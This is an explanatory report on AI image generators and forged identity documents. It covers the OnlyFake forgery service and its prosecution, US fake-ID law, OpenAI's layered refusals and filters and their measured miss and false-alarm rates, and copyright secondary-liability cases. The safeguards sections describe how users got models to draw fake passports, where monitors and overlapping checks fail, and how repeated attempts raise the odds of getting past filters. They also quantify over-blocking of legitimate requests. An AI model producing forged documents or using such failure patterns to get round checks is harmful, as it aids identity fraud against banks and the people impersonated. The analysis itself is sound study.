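# Forged identity documents and AI image generators: refusals, filters and whether they make a general-purpose tool lawful

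## Fake identity documents, image generators and the law they meet

An AI image generator makes a picture from a written description, an uploaded photograph or both. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each include one. Companies offer these general-purpose tools to the public for many uses, but people can misuse them for forgery. A forged-document request is a request for a picture that looks like a genuine official document but is not one, such as a passport page or driving licence with any name and face the user chooses. If the tool complies, the user has a digital fake ID, an image file that looks like a scan or photograph of a government identity document even if no physical card exists.

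The companies build their generators to refuse requests for fake identity documents, using training, instructions and separate filters, but the generators do not always refuse. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* describes a June 2026 audit by the detection company AI or Not, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and other products produced fake identity documents good enough to look authentic to human reviewers.

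A dedicated forging service differs from a general-purpose image generator because its owner creates and sells it to produce fake documents. American prosecutors have pursued several such services. One of the best documented is the website OnlyFake, whose creator pleaded guilty in February 2026. His case shows how existing law treats a person who sells forgeries made by software. It is much less clear how that law treats a company whose general-purpose tool draws the same picture at a customer's request.

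### Why a picture of a passport is worth money

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges must verify a new customer's identity before opening an account, a check known as "know your customer", or KYC. In the United States, the USA PATRIOT Act mandates these checks to prevent money laundering and the financing of terrorism, according to eSecurity Planet's *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty*. Because customers who sign up on a phone cannot present a document in person, many institutions accept a scan or photograph of it instead, according to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

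Forged images are valuable because a border officer can read a passport's chip and tilt its hologram to the light, but a bank that receives only a photograph can do neither. Joseph Cox, a journalist at the news site 404 Media, compares a convincing scan to a skeleton key. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) describes how a criminal can use one to open a bank account, buy and sell Bitcoin or rent a safehouse under someone else's name or an invented one.

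The picture has to get past software, human reviewers or both. Much of the software reads the document's text and looks up the details in databases. A forger who puts a real person's leaked name, address and date of birth on a fake licence has a good chance of passing such a lookup, because the data are true. Resistant AI's *The truth about OnlyFake and generative AI fraud* argues that identity checks have relied on these lookups for years and neglected whether the document itself is real. Resistant AI sells software that examines documents, so it has a commercial reason to argue this.

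A forgery does not have to be very good, because a fraudster can try different services and only has to pass the weakest check among them. Au10tix, another identity-checking company, ran a couple of OnlyFake's products through its own system, and the first layer flagged them on four issues. Its chief business development officer, Ofer Friedman, said the hype was bigger than the quality, in Biometric Update's *Au10tix researchers discover relaunched fake ID generation site OnlyFake*. Yet Au10tix's researchers were surprised to find that these fakes had passed various automated checks elsewhere.

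### OnlyFake

Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian now aged 28, started by forging documents by hand. He told Cox that he would sit in his grandfather's apartment for more than twelve hours straight with a passport scan open in Photoshop. He swapped the portrait, reworked the machine-readable zone (the code at the foot of the page that scanners read), and matched the dimensions and quirks of each country's design. One high-quality document could take him a week. To work faster, he made templates in which he had to change only the personal details. Then he built a website that filled in the templates with whatever a customer typed. He turned to generative AI last, after it had gone mainstream.

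Evidence from Russian-language forums fits this order of events. Jan Indra of Resistant AI followed an account named Prostootrisovka (roughly "just drawing"), whose holder claimed to run the service. *Chasing OnlyFake* (Indra, 2025) dates the first accounts to autumn 2020 and the first websites, under the name "passport cloud", to early 2021. At that stage the business was an ordinary template shop, selling templates for passports, identity cards, driving licences, utility bills and payment cards. Intel 471, a threat-intelligence company that had been watching the same seller since February 2021, reports in *Can deepfakes bypass online ID verifications* that the seller claimed a staff of six and more than 300 templates. The business took the OnlyFake name in 2022, and by April 2023 its site was running "Generator 3.0", which could produce documents in batches from a spreadsheet of names.

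The customer's side of it resembled any online shop. The menu, as the U.S. Attorney's Office lists it, offered driving licences for all fifty states, US passports and passport cards, Social Security cards, and passports for about 56 other countries. Buyers could choose whether the result should look like a flat scan or like a snapshot of a document lying on a table. They paid in cryptocurrency. Indra gives the price list:

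| Documents in the package | Price | Price per document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | $15.00 |
| 10 | $99 | $9.90 |
| 50 | $249 | $4.98 |
| 150 | $499 | $3.33 |
| 1,000 | $1,500 | $1.50 |

An order for a thousand fake passports is unlikely to be for personal use. Indra interprets the bulk discounts as a shift towards organised fraud, and the single $15 document as mainly a test purchase.

OnlyFake became famous in February 2024 through 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*. The reporters generated a California driving licence that appeared to be lying on a fluffy carpet, and used another of the site's fakes to pass the identity check at OKX, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The owner, who called himself John Wick, advertised that the site could produce up to 20,000 documents a day, which nobody outside the business seems to have confirmed. The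 site went offline within days, 404 Media reported in a follow-up. Nazarenko panicked and destroyed his laptop and emails, according to Cox (2026) in *An AI Fraud Kingpin’s Confessions*. But Au10tix found the business at a new address in March, and the original site was back by mid-April.

Between May and June 2024, undercover FBI agents bought five documents from OnlyFake: a New York identity card, a New York driving licence, a US passport, a US passport card and a Social Security card. This list comes from Frank on Fraud's summary of the indictment, *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*; eSecurity Planet separately reports the undercover purchases. According to the summary, a customer-service representative gave one of the agents tips on getting the fakes past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. The indictment also alleges that Nazarenko knew his documents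 were selling in bulk on forums that criminals commonly use. Frank on Fraud also reports that a disclaimer on the site allowed customers to use the products only "as a joke for friends". The prosecutors' press release mentions neither the tips nor the disclaimer, so the source for both is Frank on Fraud's second-hand account.

Romania extradited Nazarenko to the United States in September 2025. On 26 February 2026 he pleaded guilty in Manhattan to one count of conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents, which carries a maximum of 15 years in prison. He also agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds from the site. The U.S. Attorney's Office puts the output at "at least approximately 10,000" documents. At the full price of $15, that many documents would bring in $150,000, well short of the forfeited sum, and the bulk price would bring in far less. Either the site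 made many more documents than prosecutors could count, or much of the money came from something else, such as the sale of templates or a rise in the value of the cryptocurrency.

On 26 June 2026, the judge sentenced Nazarenko to time served. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that the judge considered a year behind bars sufficient punishment. The court dismissed six of the seven counts in the indictment at the prosecutors' request, according to *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that draws on court papers. Nazarenko had expected to fly home straight away, but immigration officers detained him in Newark. By November he was free and living in Asia.

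### How much of it was AI

AI played a smaller part in the site than the publicity suggested. Law360 called the site "artificial intelligence-driven", and RIA Novosti says American investigators believed it made its documents with AI. The people who examined the output closely were more sceptical. 404 Media said in 2024 that it had seen no evidence of generative AI tools in the service, and Resistant AI quotes this with approval.

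In Resistant AI's reconstruction, software automatically assembled a stack of layers, much as a person would in Photoshop: a background, the blank document, the machine-readable zone, the hologram, the signature, the portrait and the text. The site's list of frequently asked questions supports this account. According to the list, customers could not download the finished Photoshop file because they would then be able to steal the templates. AI probably supplied some of the portraits and signatures, for customers who did not upload their own, but Resistant AI based even this on the seller's advertising. Nazarenko's statement to Cox that he added generative AI late fits such a limited role, although it leaves unclear what the AI did.

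One reason for using templates was that image models of that period struggled to render text correctly and to produce the same layout twice, and an identity document consists mostly of text in a fixed layout. The June 2026 audit suggests that these problems have largely gone. A general-purpose tool can now draw the whole document on request, without the years Nazarenko spent collecting and correcting templates.

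### What the federal statute forbids

The main American law on fake identity documents is section 1028 of title 18 of the United States Code, which Congress passed in 1982. The text, available on govinfo, lists eight offences, three of which matter most for image generators.

| Offence | The act | The state of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 1028(a)(1) | Producing a false identification document without lawful authority | Knowledge | 15 years for an apparent US federal document, a birth certificate, a driving licence or a personal identity card, or for more than five documents of any kind; usually 5 years otherwise |
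| § 1028(a)(2) | Transferring a false identification document | Knowledge of the transfer, and knowledge that someone stole the document or produced it without lawful authority | The same |
| § 1028(a)(5) | Producing, transferring or possessing a document-making implement | Knowledge, and the intent that someone will use the implement to make a false document or another such implement | 15 years |

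The maximum rises to 20 years when the offence facilitates drug trafficking, and to 30 when it facilitates terrorism. Other parts of the section apply more to the customer. They prohibit, for example, possessing five or more false documents with intent to use them unlawfully, or using another person's name or number in committing a federal crime.

The statute defines a "false identification document" as a document of a type commonly accepted as identification that appears to come from a government but does not, or a genuine one that someone has altered in order to deceive. To "produce" includes to alter or assemble, and to "transfer" includes to place a document online where others can get it. A "document-making implement" can be a template, a computer file or a piece of software, so long as it is "specifically configured or primarily used" for making identity documents, real or false, or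 further implements of the same kind. Whether an image model can fall under the third offence depends on that quoted phrase, and the *Cabrera* decision, discussed in a later section, is about how to read it.

These definitions apply whatever method the forger uses. Someone who paints a passport in Photoshop, assembles it from layers or generates it with a neural network has produced it. How much AI OnlyFake used therefore had little bearing on Nazarenko's guilt. It also matters little that his customers were all over the world and many of the passports were foreign. The section covers any document that appears to come from the United States, and also any production or transfer that affects interstate or foreign commerce, "including the transfer of a document by electronic means".

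It is not fully settled whether an image file is itself a "document". The statute does not define the word on its own. In 2000, Congress added templates and computer files to the section's list of implements and electronic transfers to the conduct it covers, which suggests that it had digital forgery in mind. But the U.S. Attorney's Office described the OnlyFake charges as among the first ever for digital fake IDs, and Nazarenko pleaded guilty, so no defence lawyer could contest the point at trial.

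### Knowledge and intent

Criminal law seldom punishes an act alone. It usually asks what the person had in mind as well, and section 1028 uses two standards.

A person acts *knowingly* when they are aware of what they are doing and of the facts that make it fit the law's description. A courier who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing that it contains a fake passport has transferred the passport, but not knowingly. Being unaware that a statute prohibits the act is generally no defence. American courts can also treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, so a courier who suspects the truth and avoids looking may still be found to have acted knowingly.

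*Intent* means what a person aims to bring about. A shopkeeper who sells laminating machines may know in a general way that someone will use one to finish a fake card, but she does not intend the forgery if she does not sell the machines for that purpose and would be just as happy if nobody did it. If she shows a customer how to laminate a fake card so that the bank will not notice the forgery, a jury can reasonably conclude that she wants it to succeed. Juries infer intent from what people do, what they say and how they make their money.

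The evidence against OnlyFake on this point was strong. Everything it sold imitated an official document or something close to one. According to the indictment, its staff coached a buyer on beating identity checks. Its operators also advertised their customers' successes. By Indra's count, they claimed to have defeated the checks of more than 50 companies, and they often offered a screenshot of the verified account as proof.

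The disclaimers gave very little protection against this. Read literally, the first offence requires no intention to deceive, so a person who knowingly makes a realistic driving licence without authority commits it even if the licence is a joke for friends. The relaunched site went further and told visitors, "Do not use the images illegally!" It said that buying a template was legal and that only making a plastic card from one was a crime. This was poor legal advice, because the statute lists templates and computer files among the possible implements. The same notice restricted the images to films, television and "web illustrations (online account verification)", and the last of these comes close to naming the fraud that the notice was meant to disown.

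### The tool and the service

The FBI investigated VerifTools, a marketplace similar to OnlyFake, from August 2022 to August 2025 and seized more than $6.4 million in illicit funds, according to Indra (2025), in *How the FBI took down a template farm (except it didn’t)*. Biometric Update's *US, Bangladesh authorities shut down online network of fake ID shops* reports that the Justice Department, working with police in Dhaka, also seized a network of sites that sold digital versions of passports, Montana driving licences and Social Security cards. One man faces charges. The statute applies easily to all of these services because their software made only forgeries, so the owners knew what it was producing.

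To the customer, though, a general-purpose tool that fails to refuse works much like OnlyFake. The customer supplies a name and a face, and the company's computers return a picture. But OnlyFake's owner built his site for forgery, while the maker of a general-purpose tool sells something that most people use for other things, and usually instructs it to refuse forgery requests. Nazarenko also knew what each sale was. At a large AI company, probably no employee ever sees the fake passport the model has drawn, although the company may know from audits and its own testing that some requests get through. It is hard to say whether such general knowledge meets the requirement in section 1028, and how a company's refusals and filters affect the answer.

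There are three views on who breaks the law when a member of the public gets a general-purpose image generator to draw a fake passport, and on whether safeguards make the tool lawful. The first is that the user alone is the forger, because the user chose to make the document and the generator is an instrument like Photoshop or a pen. The second is that the company made the document, because its model drew it on the company's computers. The third is that offering the tool is lawful only if the company has taken reasonable steps to stop it from producing forgeries.

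## How image generators are built to refuse a forged document

Judging whether a company has taken reasonable steps against forgery requires knowing what steps it could take, and most of them are possible only because the company runs the model itself. When a user types a request into ChatGPT, the words go to OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI can check the request, any photograph that came with it, and the finished picture before sending it back. Products that work this way are usually called *hosted*.

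OpenAI describes its checks in system cards, which set out a model's risks and safeguards. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers the version before the current one, Images 2.6, which came out in November. A user of Images 2.5 might, for example, upload a selfie and ask for a photograph of a California driving licence with that face, an invented name and a date of birth that makes the holder 21.

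### The written policy

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not mention forged documents, passports, driving licences or identity cards. The closest rules ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and "illicit activities, goods, or services". A separate rule forbids using someone's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That rule would cover a licence with a stranger's face on it, but not one with the user's own selfie.

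The general bans probably cover the selfie licence anyway, because a licence with a false date of birth has few uses besides deceiving someone. A film prop is harder to judge. The ban on deceit seems not to apply, because the props designer does not mean to deceive a bank or a barman, but the prop may still be "illicit", since section 1028 can cover even a joke licence. Somebody at the company has to turn these broad words into a rule that software can apply to a particular picture.

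OpenAI seems to have more detailed rules for this purpose. *4o 이미지 생성 소개* (2025), the Korean version of its launch announcement for GPT-4o's image generator, explains that the company trained a reasoning model to work directly from safety specifications written by people, and used it during development to find and resolve ambiguities in its policies. Those specifications may well name identity documents, but the public policy does not, so a props designer cannot tell from it whether ChatGPT is supposed to help.

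OpenAI also prohibits "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, the ban on testing covers an outsider who asks for fake passports to find out whether ChatGPT will make them, the kind of test AI or Not ran in June 2026. Anyone who breaks any of these rules can lose access. But a written policy stops only people who read and obey it, and OpenAI relies on software to stop everyone else.

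### Checks on the request

In ChatGPT, the user talks to a language model, which calls the image generator when it needs a picture. The chat model can refuse a request by not making the call. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes this refusal as the first line of defence and attributes it to post-training, when developers teach a language model how to behave.

The chat model's advantage is that it can consider earlier messages, such as a question ten minutes before about which cryptocurrency exchanges accept a photographed licence. But it cannot check what users tell it about themselves, and a fraudster can type the same sentence as a props designer.

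For Images 2.5, OpenAI supplements the chat model's own refusals with "LLM-based policy checks", in which a large language model checks each request before it reaches the image generator. The company calls this step an "upstream refusal", although a separate check that blocks a request works more like a filter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) described the same step in the previous version as the work of safety classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. A language model is probably better at handling unusual requests because it can apply a written rule to them, while a classifier depends more on their resemblance to its training examples.

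A request that gets past this point goes to a second program, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model and uses as a monitor. It examines all the text and every uploaded image, and if it finds a violation in either, the generator doesn't start. The output image doesn't exist yet, so any decision based on the words is partly a guess about the result. A request for a driving licence might produce a cartoon, a labelled diagram for a driving school or a convincing scan.

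Uploaded photographs pose a different problem because the image and the instruction can each be innocent on their own. Someone might upload a photograph of their own licence to have the address blurred before sending it to a landlord. "Change the date to 14 June" is a normal request for a party invitation, but with a licence it is a request for a forgery. OpenAI's listed safeguards for Images 2.5 include a "combined analysis of input images and prompts" to catch malicious edits. Analysing the two together still does not show whether the face in an uploaded selfie is the user's own.

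### Checks on the finished picture

If the generator does draw the licence, the monitor examines the image before the user receives it and can still block it. This check matters most for forgery because it depends on whether the picture looks like a California licence, however the user phrased the request.

A picture doesn't show what it will be used for. The same image of a licence could be used in a training manual for nightclub staff, in a film, or to open a bank account fraudulently. A company that tries to prevent the fraud by examining pictures has to either block realistic licences in general or accept some forgeries in order to allow the legitimate uses. For Images 2.5, OpenAI trained the monitor to reason about the intent of the prompt as well as the content policies, which helps when the prompt reveals the intent.

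The monitor also needs a rule about identity documents. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes a free tool that lacks one. Developers send it text or pictures, and it returns scores for thirteen kinds of harmful content, including harassment, self-harm and violence, but not forged documents. The closest category, "illicit", covers advice on how to commit illicit acts and works only on text. A picture sent without text automatically scores zero in that category, even if it shows a perfect fake passport. OpenAI does not present this tool as the filter inside ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's own filter may be much stricter about documents. But an app developer who relies on the free tool alone will get no warning about forged ones.

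An image generator can compromise between blocking a picture and delivering it by producing something that resembles the request but is less useful to a forger. ChatGPT appeared to start doing this in April 2025. Borys Musielak, a Polish engineer and investor, had used it to make a fake passport and claimed that it would pass most automated identity checks. Other people copied him, and pictures of fake Aadhaar and PAN cards, the Indian identity and tax cards, spread on social media. ChatGPT soon began rejecting such requests, according to Biometric Update's *Social buzzes with ChatGPT-generated passports and ID cards*, and some of the documents it still made had "sample", "demo" or "not for official use" written across them. Biometric Update was unsure whether OpenAI had added these labels on purpose.

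A year later OpenAI was deliberately training Images 2.0 to do something similar. The system has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons about a request before drawing, and OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe one instead of doing what the user asked. A licence marked "sample" is good enough for the manual and perhaps for the film. A bank's software should reject it if the mark is still in the picture when the bank receives it.

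### After the picture leaves

OpenAI attaches two marks of origin to the pictures it delivers. One is C2PA metadata, a record of the picture's origin stored in the image file in a format many companies share. The other is SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind that slightly alters the image in a pattern a detector can recognise. OpenAI uses both because the watermark makes the record of origin more resilient. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it also has an internal search tool that uses a picture's technical features to work out whether its own model made it.

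These marks don't prevent the forgery, and they help only if the recipient checks for them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* points out that C2PA metadata is invisible without a special verification tool, and that it was unclear who used OpenAI's internal tool or when. A bank whose software checks for C2PA and SynthID could catch our user's licence if the marks survive, which a later section discusses. Even then, a mark would not quite prove forgery, because it shows only that an AI tool produced or edited the file. A customer who had asked ChatGPT to straighten a crooked photograph of a real licence would also be submitting a marked file.

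The checks described so far each deal with a single request or picture. By monitoring accounts, a company can also notice a user who asks for twenty licences in an evening. OpenAI describes such a procedure in detail only for biological weapons and similar dangers. Automated systems and human reviewers search past conversations for that kind of misuse, and the company suspends some accounts where it continues. OpenAI also mentions broader monitoring and enforcement across its image products, but doesn't say whether this includes looking for forgers. Its usage policies allow it to cut off any forgers it finds.

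### Where some of the layers are missing

Some requests bypass the ChatGPT app because other companies build OpenAI's generator into their own products through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI's *Image generation*, another guide for developers, describes two ways to do this. One places the generator inside a conversation with a language model, much as in ChatGPT. The other sends a single prompt directly to the image model, with no earlier conversation that might reveal the purpose of the request.

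OpenAI also lets developers set image moderation to "auto", the default, or to "low", which is less restrictive. It does not specify which kinds of picture the lower setting lets through. OpenAI may require a developer's organisation to verify its identity before using the image models. OpenAI can then hold that organisation responsible, but it may not know who the developer's customers are.

Developers differ in how much they try to block. In 2025 The Decoder wrote that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, placed almost no restrictions on image generation. The comment was about images in general, not identity documents, and xAI has released several models since, so it is weak evidence of how Grok would handle a request for a forged licence today.

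Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the maker cannot check the request, inspect the picture or suspend the user. Any refusal has to be built into the model or the software that comes with it, and the user controls both.

### Misses and false alarms

A filter can fail by letting a forged-document request through (a miss) or by blocking an innocent request (a false alarm). Because forgers are rare among the users of a general-purpose tool, even an accurate filter can block far more innocent requests than forgeries. In a hypothetical example, 200 out of 1,000,000 requests seek a forgery, and the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore blocks 190 forgery requests and 9,998 innocent ones.

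| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for a forgery | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Innocent requests | 9,998 | 989,802 | 999,800 |
| All requests | 10,188 | 989,812 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in fifty of the blocked requests came from a forger. A company in this position could not reasonably suspend everyone whose request it blocked, let alone report them to the police, because nearly all of them would have done nothing wrong. This is one reason monitoring usually has to look for repeated attempts.

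The assumed 1% false-alarm rate is too high for a filter that deals only with identity documents. Such a filter should not block a picture of a cat, so its false alarms would fall mostly on requests for props, office badges and student cards, and on people editing photographs of their own papers. If it wrongly blocked only one innocent request in 10,000, it would stop about 100 innocent requests along with the 190 forgeries, and about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct. The public as a whole would face far fewer wrongful blocks, although the props designer might be blocked as often as before.

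Even a low error rate matters at the scale of these products. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If filters wrongly blocked 1% of that many requests, they would stop about 40 million legitimate requests a week.

OpenAI measured both kinds of error in 2025, across all the content its policies prohibit. It tested the GPT-4o generator on requests from human red-teamers (people it asked to try to make the system produce prohibited content), on similar requests written by software, and on prompts meant to resemble everyday use. It ran each test with the filters alone and then with the chat model's refusals added. The table converts OpenAI's reported success rates into error rates.

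| Test requests | Misses, filters only | Misses, with chat model | False alarms, filters only | False alarms, with chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red-teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Everyday scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human red-teamers' requests, the chat model's refusals cut misses by about a third but more than doubled false alarms. On everyday requests, they made little difference to either. False alarms were probably more common in the red-teaming sets because the testers were exploring the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests, so even their innocent requests were close to it. A props designer's request for a driving licence is also close to that boundary, so the red-teaming false-alarm rate of 14.4% may be a better guide to the designer's experience than the everyday rate of 0.7%.

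Neither these figures nor the newer ones are specific to forged documents. For Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures and counted how often such a picture would have reached the user. Across all categories, this happened with 1.09% of the prompts for Sunburst, the more precise of its two models, and 1.41% for Flare, the faster one. Forged documents have no category of their own but would presumably belong under "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", which had the highest rates for both models, 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare. The rate for Images 2.0 was 2.45%.

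OpenAI notes that the increases are not statistically significant, so they do not show that the filters are getting worse at stopping wrongdoing. The percentages fit a set of 245 prompts, in which case the three rates represent seven, eight and six pictures. It is also unclear how many of the prompts, if any, asked for an identity document. A company could have an excellent overall score and still be poor at stopping fake passports, so tests that ask only for fake identity documents, covered in a later section, are better evidence on this question.

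### Repeated tries and overlapping filters

A miss rate describes a single request, but a forger who is refused can try again. If the filter in the invented example misses 5% of forged-document requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that it blocks ten attempts in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The forger therefore has about a 40% chance of getting at least one picture. With fourteen attempts, that chance rises above 50%.

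Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a request achieves nothing if the filter treats it the same way every time, but a person who learns from each refusal may do better than the calculation suggests. Limiting the number of attempts helps in either case. If the company suspended an account after three blocked requests, the same forger would have only about a 14% chance of success before losing the account, although this figure doesn't account for him opening another.

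A second filter helps only if it catches forgery requests that the first one misses. If two filters each miss 5% and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 5% of 5%, or one request in 400. Of the 200 forgery requests in the example, fewer than one would get through on average. But if both filters miss the same ten requests, perhaps because their makers trained them on the same examples, the second filter stops no additional forgeries. It can still block more innocent requests. If each filter wrongly blocks a different 1% of innocent requests, together they will block nearly 20,000.

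OpenAI has published figures on how much its filters overlap. To test Images 2.0, it let the model respond freely to prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI treated the consensus as the correct answer. It then worked out which forbidden pictures its prompt check would have stopped and which its image check would have stopped. It did this for both the standard mode and the thinking mode described above.

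| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| At least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Misses as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

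In standard mode, the image check missed 87 forbidden pictures, and the prompt check caught 60 of those. This raised the share of forbidden pictures caught by only 8.8 percentage points, but it cut the misses by more than two-thirds. If the checks had failed independently, about 20 pictures would have got past both, rather than 27. The two filters therefore tend somewhat to miss the same cases, but the prompt check is still well worth having.

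The thinking mode shows a stronger overlap, between the filters and the model's own behaviour. This mode turns many harmful requests into safe ones, so it produced forbidden pictures less than a third as often as the standard mode. Forbidden pictures still reached the user almost as often, 0.84% of the time against 0.87%, because the filters missed 12.5% of those the thinking mode produced, compared with 3.9% in the standard mode. The most plausible explanation is that the thinking mode avoided the obvious cases, which the filters would have caught anyway, and the remaining pictures were harder to detect.

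## The view that the user is the forger and the tool is lawful

When a request gets past every filter and ChatGPT draws a convincing fake California licence, somebody has probably broken section 1028. One view is that only the user has, and that a tool with wide lawful uses is lawful with or without a filter. On this view, the police should look for the person who asked for the fake and not pursue the company.

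No AI company seems to have had to defend this position over a forged document. Lawyers have developed it in copyright disputes, where film studios and record companies can afford to sue. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, an image-generation company, over pictures of their characters. In July 2026 Midjourney told the court that an online provider is not liable merely because some users use its service to infringe copyright, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026).

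Some law firms apply the same reasoning to AI tools in general. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) argues that a provider should not be liable for its users' infringements if the tool has substantial legitimate uses and the provider does not market, design or steer it towards infringement. Buchalter (2026) concludes that copyright owners may have to "go after the users who have created the content". Legal scholars often also start with the user as the possible infringer, but do not necessarily conclude that the provider should escape liability. Anderson, in a note for a New York University law journal, treats the model's user as the possible direct infringer and asks whether the developer is liable for the user's act. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* discusses image generators under the heading "The Modern Day Betamax", a reference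 to Sony's video recorder.

The Betamax case is about secondary liability, or legal responsibility for another person's wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes two forms of it in copyright law. *Contributory* liability falls on someone who intentionally encourages or induces the infringement. *Vicarious* liability falls on someone, such as a concert venue owner, who profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. A company that itself infringes copyright is directly liable, so neither doctrine is needed.

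### The video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony in the 1970s because people were using the Betamax to record films and programmes off the air, though Sony had copied nothing itself. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that selling copying equipment does not make the seller a contributory infringer if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". One such use was recording broadcasts with the copyright owner's consent, which some owners, including the major sports leagues and the children's television host Mister Rogers, were happy to give. Another was recording a programme at home to watch it later, which the Court held was fair use even if the owner objected.

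Law professor Tyler Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that Stevens worded his test three different ways in three consecutive sentences. The product had to be "widely used" for legitimate purposes, merely "capable" of substantial lawful uses, or capable of "commercially significant" ones. A general-purpose image generator would pass under any of these wordings.

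Stevens borrowed the test from patent law, where courts used it to work out what a seller intended. Someone who sells a thing that is, as an old patent case put it, "good for nothing else" but infringement presumably intends his customers to infringe. A video recorder has so many other uses that a court can infer almost nothing about Sony's intentions from the sale. Applied to forgery, this reasoning would count against OnlyFake's document generator but not against ChatGPT.

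### The file-sharing programs

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers, and most of what people copied was music and film they had no right to. A lower court ruled for the companies because their programs also had lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court set that ruling aside. It held that a company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringements, however many lawful uses the device has. This form of liability, called inducement, requires more than knowing that some customers will infringe or doing ordinary business such as offering technical support.

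The Court relied on three features of the evidence, which it set out in its opinion, as published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The table applies these features to forged documents.

| Evidence against Grokster and StreamCast | OnlyFake | A general-purpose image generator |
|---|---|---|
| They courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had shut down after losing in court | Its operators advertised that their fakes had beaten the identity checks of more than 50 companies | Its maker advertises other uses and usually forbids deceit |
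| They had not tried to develop filters | Forgery was the product | Its maker filters requests and pictures, with some misses |
| Their advertising income grew with use of the software, and most of that use was infringing | It charged customers for fake documents | Forgeries are probably a tiny share of what customers pay for |

The lack of filters counted against Grokster and StreamCast only because there was other evidence of the companies' intent. The Court added in footnote 12 that without such evidence, no court could find a company contributorily liable merely for failing to take steps against infringement, if its device had substantial lawful uses. That footnote is the best authority in the older cases for the view that an image generator needs no filter to be lawful.

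Justice Stephen Breyer gave a practical reason for this in a separate opinion. The studios claimed that Grokster could easily filter out infringing files, while Grokster and several computer science professors said it could not. Breyer wrote that under the *Sony* rule, a judge does not necessarily have to decide who is right. He feared that a more demanding rule would expose inventors to long, costly trials and leave them guessing how a court would later judge their technical choices. Fake licences would raise the same problem, because under a rule that required filters, a court would have to decide, perhaps years later, how strict an image generator's filter should have been.

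### The internet provider

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox Communications, which has no connection with the journalist Joseph Cox, sells internet access to millions of households. This time Sony's music company was among the plaintiffs. Over two years, Cox received at least 163,148 notices of copyright infringement by its subscribers and cut off 32 subscribers for infringing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Ochoa writes that it cut off hundreds of thousands in the same period for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

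All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is "tailored" to it, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither. It kept serving accounts that it knew had infringed repeatedly, but Thomas held that this was not enough. He also quoted *Grokster*'s footnote 12 in the main text of his opinion, so the Court has now applied to a service a statement it first made about a device.

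For over fifty years, federal appeals courts had held people liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Thomas rejected that standard in a few pages. Cotropia and Gibson (2026) write in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that his opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", though they warn critics not to miss the larger point.

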